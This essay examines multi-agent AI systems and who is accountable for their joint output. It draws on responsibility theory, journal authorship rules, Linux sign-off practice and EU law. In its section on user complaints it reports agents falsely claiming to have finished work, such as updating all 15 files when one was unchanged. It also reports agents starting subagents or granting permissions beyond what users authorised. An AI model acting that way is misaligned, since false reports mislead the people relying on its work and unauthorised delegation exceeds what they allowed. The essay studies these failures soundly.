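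A lead on the bus report could do the first half of this by giving every writer the entry "fleet: 412 buses, including reserves", but no program would check that each section used the number correctly.

### Advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises many business customers to move their subagents' work back into one main agent. It recommends using an agent with "skills", which are sets of instructions the agent loads only when a task needs them. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, agents with skills often gave better results than subagents or a single enormous prompt, and often cost less and responded faster.

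Many of the designs Anthropic advises against follow a company's organisation chart. Each department builds an agent for its own product, and another agent coordinates them. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service agent, and found it hard to make them sound like the same company. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the advice, lists other problems that Anthropic found in large organisations. Details disappear at handoffs, and departments build overlapping subagents without settling who is responsible for what. Each department tests its own part but nobody measures the overall result, so every subagent could score very well without the organisation knowing whether customers get consistent answers.

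KIberblick also lists the "Frankenprompt", a prompt to which each department adds its own rules until the rules contradict one another. Moving everything into one agent won't fix the contradictions, and could make them worse, unless somebody has the authority to decide between the departments.

Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work, for verification, and when one agent struggles with its tools or with conflicting instructions. It recommends them for a full context only if the single agent's results measurably decline. Subagents are also useful for giving different parts of a system different permissions. Anthropic's own research system does parallel work, so the October advice is consistent with the account from June 2025.

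Little evidence supports Anthropic's advice to use fewer agents. KIberblick mentions one customer whose agent became about twice as fast, and notes that Anthropic doesn't name its customers. But Anthropic charges by the token, so it has no obvious short-term interest in giving this advice.

### What users notice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, three about coding and five about AI agents more broadly. They used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types.

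Only one type of failure, "unsanctioned delegation", is specifically about subagents. It means that an agent started subagents it didn't need or gave them more permissions than the user had authorised. It accounts for 42 of the failures, or 0.6%.

A lack of user complaints about handoffs between agents is weak evidence that these handoffs rarely fail, because users can complain only about what they see, and they usually can't see a handoff. In a survey of 73 experienced users, the failures rated most serious were generally those rated hardest to notice, and unsanctioned delegation was among both. The number of Reddit complaints about a type of failure was also almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). However, the survey was small, with only 14 to 17 people rating each type of failure.

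The study is even less informative about incoherent output. None of the 23 types covers output whose parts contradict one another, and the researchers excluded complaints that an agent simply couldn't do a task.

False reports of finished work were much more common, with 679 cases (10.3%). One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user learned that it had left one unchanged. The researchers don't separate single agents from teams here, but a lead agent is in a similar position to that user when a subagent reports back. If the lead accepts a false report, the error goes into the joint product. The lead agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study probably would have accepted one, since no agent there checked another's factual claims against a source.

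Participants who had experienced false reports and similar failures often responded by checking the work themselves. One participant, whose agent had exceeded its authority, now routinely read the code changes before committing them instead of relying on the agent's summary. Such checking takes time, and Mittal and colleagues point out that raw execution traces are cumbersome to read because they list events in order without showing which part of the request each one served. They suggest grouping an agent's actions by goal and giving users evidence other than the agent's own account, such as screenshots or a short replay of the run.

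## Who answers for the finished work

Suppose a consultancy sells a city a report that plans charging points for 380 buses, and after building them the city discovers that it needed enough for 412. The lead agent never defined "fleet", a subagent counted only the buses on the road, and an editing agent didn't notice the difference. An employee of the consultancy read the report quickly and approved it. One outside company had supplied the model, and another had written the software that coordinates the agents. Every person and company involved can point to somebody else's part in the mistake.

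### The problem of many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) sets out the usual conditions for holding people responsible for an outcome: something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they didn't act under compulsion or in ignorance. In a large organisation, the people who know about a weakness may not be the ones with the power to fix it.

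Thompson argues that describing the outcome more precisely often shows who is responsible. Perhaps nobody is responsible for the whole shortage of charging points, but the employee may well be responsible for approving a report without comparing the figures in its sections. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it looks, because competent officials should expect common kinds of mistake even if they can't foresee the particular one. Conflicts between sections written by different agents are now a well-known kind of mistake, so a consultancy that never checks for them can't easily say it was surprised.

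Some harm may still be unaccounted for, because the damage can far exceed any one person's wrongdoing. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible example. Some individuals were responsible for the crash, but arguably not enough to account for all the harm.

Thompson's remedy is to name specific people in advance who must monitor how the organisation works and change it when necessary. If they neglect that job, they are clearly to blame, even when many people contributed to the failure. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals and wrote, for instance, that "information was not shared". Thompson objects that such a sentence doesn't show whose job needs to change.

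### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

According to Braham and van Hees in *Voids or Fragmentation*, people are responsible for an outcome if they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, if their conduct helped cause the outcome, and if they had a reasonable chance to avoid contributing to it. The paper examines the possibility that nobody meets these conditions, a situation it calls a responsibility void.

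In their example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to choose between two equally likely places. Each picks one, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for this, because neither had an option that made it less likely. Two subagents that have to guess what "fleet" means are in much the same position, whether or not a model can be morally responsible for anything.

But whether there is a void depends on how far back we look. Either friend could have asked about the meeting place beforehand, and the person who set up the consultancy's run could have required a definition of "fleet". If that person counts as a participant, somebody had a chance to prevent the clash.

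Some other apparent voids in responsibility also disappear on inspection. Philip Pettit found one in the discursive dilemma, where majority votes can imply a conclusion that every member of a committee rejects. Braham and van Hees reply that the members could have voted strategically to prevent this. Their earlier paper, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), had already called such pessimism about joint action "too quick".

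#### Why clear responsibility needs one person in control

Even without a void, different people may be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. Suppose a hiring committee's vote ends in a three-way tie between Alice and Ben, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice contributed to the tie and made it more likely that the department would hire a social choice theorist, so that member is responsible for this feature of the result, but not for the department hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist.

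Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure can exclude both voids and fragmentation only if one person can force any outcome, whatever the others do. Otherwise, at least one combination of choices will produce a void or fragmentation, though that combination may rarely occur. They consider fragmentation less bad than a void. If somebody is always responsible for a serious harm, somebody has a reason to prevent it next time.

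An employee would come close to having that kind of control if they could rewrite every line of the bus report, but not if they could only approve or reject it, because rejecting a bad report doesn't produce a good one. The theorem also assumes that people know the relevant facts. Putting one person in charge therefore makes responsibility clear only if that person has the time and information to use their power.

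### How decisive each contribution was

Causes are often treated as all or nothing, but Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility. Take a contribution that helped cause an outcome, and let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contribution alone. Then

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1).

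If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single voter could have changed the result. A voter would have been decisive only if five others had voted the other way, making the result 6 to 5, so *k* = 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1.

The same calculation shows how the rules for reviewers affect their responsibility:

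| Decision | *k* | Degree for each person who voted for it |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate wins 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| A candidate wins 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Three reviewers approve a report that two could have blocked | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three reviewers approve a report that any one could have blocked | 0 | 1 |

When reviewers decide by majority and all agree, adding more of them dilutes each one's responsibility, but this doesn't happen if each reviewer can veto the work.

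These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of the damages. After a 6–5 vote, each of the six people in the majority has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so it is better suited to splitting credit or costs.

#### What people knew

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because their definition of responsibility ignores what people knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But before firing, each had a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

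A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should expect before acting. If the employee thinks there is a 5% chance that the bus report contains a serious error, and only that employee can block it, their degree of blame for releasing a faulty report is 0.05. This seems to reward not checking the report. Chockler and Halpern point out that what a person should have known may matter more in legal arguments. If a competent reviewer would have put the chance at 40%, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.4.

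The definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds that the definitions also ignore utility, or how good or bad each outcome is. Releasing a report with a misspelt street name could therefore receive the same score as releasing one with 32 missing charging points.

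### Three views of who should answer

#### Whoever releases the work

The simplest rule is that the person or company that puts its name to the work answers for all of it. Bjerre defends a version of this rule for books in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (2026). A Danish minister had told an entrepreneur that someone who uses AI for an autobiography has not written it. Bjerre replies that an author is the person who can answer for a text, even if other people or machines produced parts of it.

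Pennock (2026) similarly argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that agents can't be authors of scientific work because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The scientists who use them must oversee the agents carefully, disclose what the agents did, and answer questions about the research.

This helps the city, because it knows who sold it the report and doesn't have to find out how many agents worked on it.

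A signatory who can't check the work becomes a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the same danger for the junior staff who correct the mistakes of supposedly autonomous systems. Their work is mostly invisible until the system fails, and then they may be liable.

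Some outputs are also too long to read. At one line per second, reading the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof would take about 150 days without sleep. A mathematician can still vouch for that proof, because a computer has checked every step and a person mainly has to check that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly. The employee who approves the bus report has no comparable computer check to rely on.

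The objection is much stronger against blaming the employee than against holding the consultancy to account. The consultancy chose to use the agents, collected the fee and decided how much time to allow for checking, so it can reasonably answer to the city for the whole report. The employee answers to the consultancy only for checks that were feasible.

People can keep real responsibility while using AI under the right conditions. Bjerre cites a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, in which AI used as a second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82% while the doctors remained responsible. But a doctor can examine the patient and compare the AI's answer with an independent judgment, while someone who receives a finished report from a team of agents may never have formed a judgment of their own.

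#### Everyone in the supply chain

Another view is that the companies that made the work possible share responsibility for it. Medsker and Virmani argue that a system's apparent decisions always trace back to human choices about its training, permissions and deployment. Calling the system "autonomous" hides those choices. If the company behind the coordinating software knew that its lead agents often leave terms undefined and didn't warn anyone, it seems unfair to hold only the consultancy responsible.

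However, the city can't easily establish what each supplier knew or did, and every supplier has an interest in describing its own part as minor. Braham and van Hees make the related point that fragmented responsibility forces people to weigh one party's contribution against another's and gives anyone who wants to avoid blame something to dispute.

This difficulty is smaller if the customer can claim everything from one company, which then recovers part of the cost from its suppliers. The customer doesn't have to wait while the suppliers argue about their shares, which may take years.

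#### Nobody, without built-in provenance

The position paper *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, published in May 2026, goes further. It argues that responsibility remains subjective and unenforceable unless agent systems record, as they run, the evidence needed to trace harm to particular parties. For each party, the paper defines a causal contribution,

κ = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm without that party's relevant decisions).

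A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification, so the shares add up to 1.

Suppose three companies supplied the lead, the subagent and the reviewer in the example of the missing unit. Correcting any one of the three agents would have prevented the failure, so κ is 1 for each company. If only the suppliers of the lead and the reviewer could have foreseen the problem, their shares are equal and the third supplier's is zero. But the formulas don't determine the size of those equal shares, so people would have to settle it some other way. The two companies could each bear 50%, or they could each bear 10% and leave 80% to institutions.

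The paper's experiments don't measure κ either. They test whether a program can predict from an unfinished run that it will fail. In one set of web-browsing tasks, a badly aimed search query about a quarter of the way through was associated with a 51% risk of failure. The researchers hold the developer of the search skill responsible for this, for not setting proper limits. That may be fair, but it is their own judgment, and the prediction doesn't show what would have happened if the developer had acted differently.

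The best objection comes from the paper itself, which concedes that even without full provenance, the responsible parties "can always be identified" from a list of who supplied which component. A customer can therefore demand a correction before anyone knows which agent failed. Good records make it easier to divide the cost fairly and prevent a repetition. That is a strong reason to keep them, but it is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

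The paper also considers the objection that detailed records are expensive and favour large companies. It answers that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than lack of capability does, and that records build trust. This is plausible for high-stakes work, but keeping detailed records for a short internal memo could easily cost more than the mistakes would.

### What journals require of authors

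Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the research
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
- approval of the final version
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that questions about any part get investigated and resolved.

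Chatbots can't be authors under these rules, because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Humans are responsible for everything they submit and must disclose how they used AI. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that most publishers follow a similar position from the Committee on Publication Ethics.

Authors don't have to check every part themselves, but they should be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which parts, and should have confidence in their co-authors' integrity. This works among people because each co-author has agreed to be accountable. If a subagent wrote a part, no co-author is accountable for it unless a person agrees to be.

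ICMJE (2026) announced new guidance on data in January, along with a new section on AI. Under this guidance, all authors should be able to review the data behind a study's results, and editors may ask which of them had access and took part in the analysis. This addresses part of the scapegoat problem by making it harder for a journal to accept a signature from someone who couldn't have seen the data, though an author who could have reviewed it may not have done so.

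#### The guarantor

An author gets credit for a paper and must also answer for it, which becomes awkward when agents do most of the research. Someone who only reviewed and approved the paper may not have contributed enough to be an author, and the agents can't be authors at all, so the four criteria, applied strictly, could leave a paper with no eligible author.

In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel suggested in the medical journal *JAMA* that contributors and guarantors should replace authors on papers. Each contributor would get credit for a described piece of work. Guarantors would be people who had contributed substantially and made an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole paper, and they would answer for all of it.

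Listing contributions and naming a guarantor suits work by many instances. The list could include "a subagent searched the literature on winter range" without implying that the subagent can answer for anything, and the guarantor would be a person. However, the original proposal expected guarantors to know the project from the inside, and naming one doesn't solve the problem of work that is too large to check.

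### Who gets credit for AI-written mathematics

In mathematics, those credited with a result have not always been those responsible for it. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the technical paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. After Computational Complexity named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

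That is a reasonable argument about credit, but readers still don't know who will deal with an error in the paper. ICMJE's rules also allow a group to sign under one name, but require it to identify the members who take credit and responsibility. Mathematicians don't have to follow those rules, but they could easily adopt this requirement.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans. It states that responsibility for correct arguments and complete citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". According to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, several mathematicians didn't sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author.

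Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, treats the question as political in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. He argues that no universal concept of authorship determines who should count as an author. I think this argument is more convincing for credit than for responsibility. A community can decide to honour a model for a proof, but this wouldn't give the model the means to compensate anyone or the standing to answer a complaint. Mathematicians could credit the model and still require a named person to answer for the paper.

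### Human sign-off on code

The Linux kernel project already separates these roles. Everyone who submits code must add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to contribute it under the project's licence. The project's guidance on AI assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool used.

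A developer who has 16 agents write a change is therefore still the only one who answers for it. GitHub names its coding agent as the author of the agent's commits, but that label only records who did the work and doesn't make the agent answerable for the code.

A sign-off proves that a person accepted responsibility for the code, but not that they read it. A developer with a hundred agents can sign off on changes faster than anyone can review them. The rule works best when maintainers, who decide what enters the kernel, can refuse changes that are too large to review instead of relying on one person to vouch for whatever the agents produced.

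### What the law requires

European law has moved more slowly than some academic arguments assume. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* discusses how hard it would be to apply the presumption of fault in the EU's AI Liability Directive. Medsker and Virmani report that the EU has withdrawn that directive, which never became law. They also report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, has delayed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act until 2027–2028.

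The AI Act addresses the scapegoat problem for high-risk uses, such as systems that screen job applicants. Organisations that deploy these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A report on bus purchases would probably not count as high-risk.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so it wouldn't help a city that had bought too few chargers.

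The city would mainly rely on its contract with the consultancy and on ordinary rules about careless advice. These usually let a customer claim from the company it hired, whatever tools that company used. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a company may gain little by blaming its software.

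### A correction and a refund

In August 2026, OpenAI had to correct its account of ten AI-generated results in mathematics. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. One, about packing balls in high-dimensional space, relied on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. But OpenAI's original press release said there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade.

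Miller considered this a sign of research misconduct. Another mathematician, Francesco Fournier-Facio, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give proper credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity instead. So people may have caused part of the failure after the model had finished. Howlett doesn't report whether several instances worked on the results.

In an Australian case closer to the bus report, the consultancy Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to repay the final instalment of its fee for a government report, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited works that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte used a set of tools based on GPT-4o, but not whether several instances were involved. The government got part of its money back without any public finding about which step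 in those tools produced the false references.
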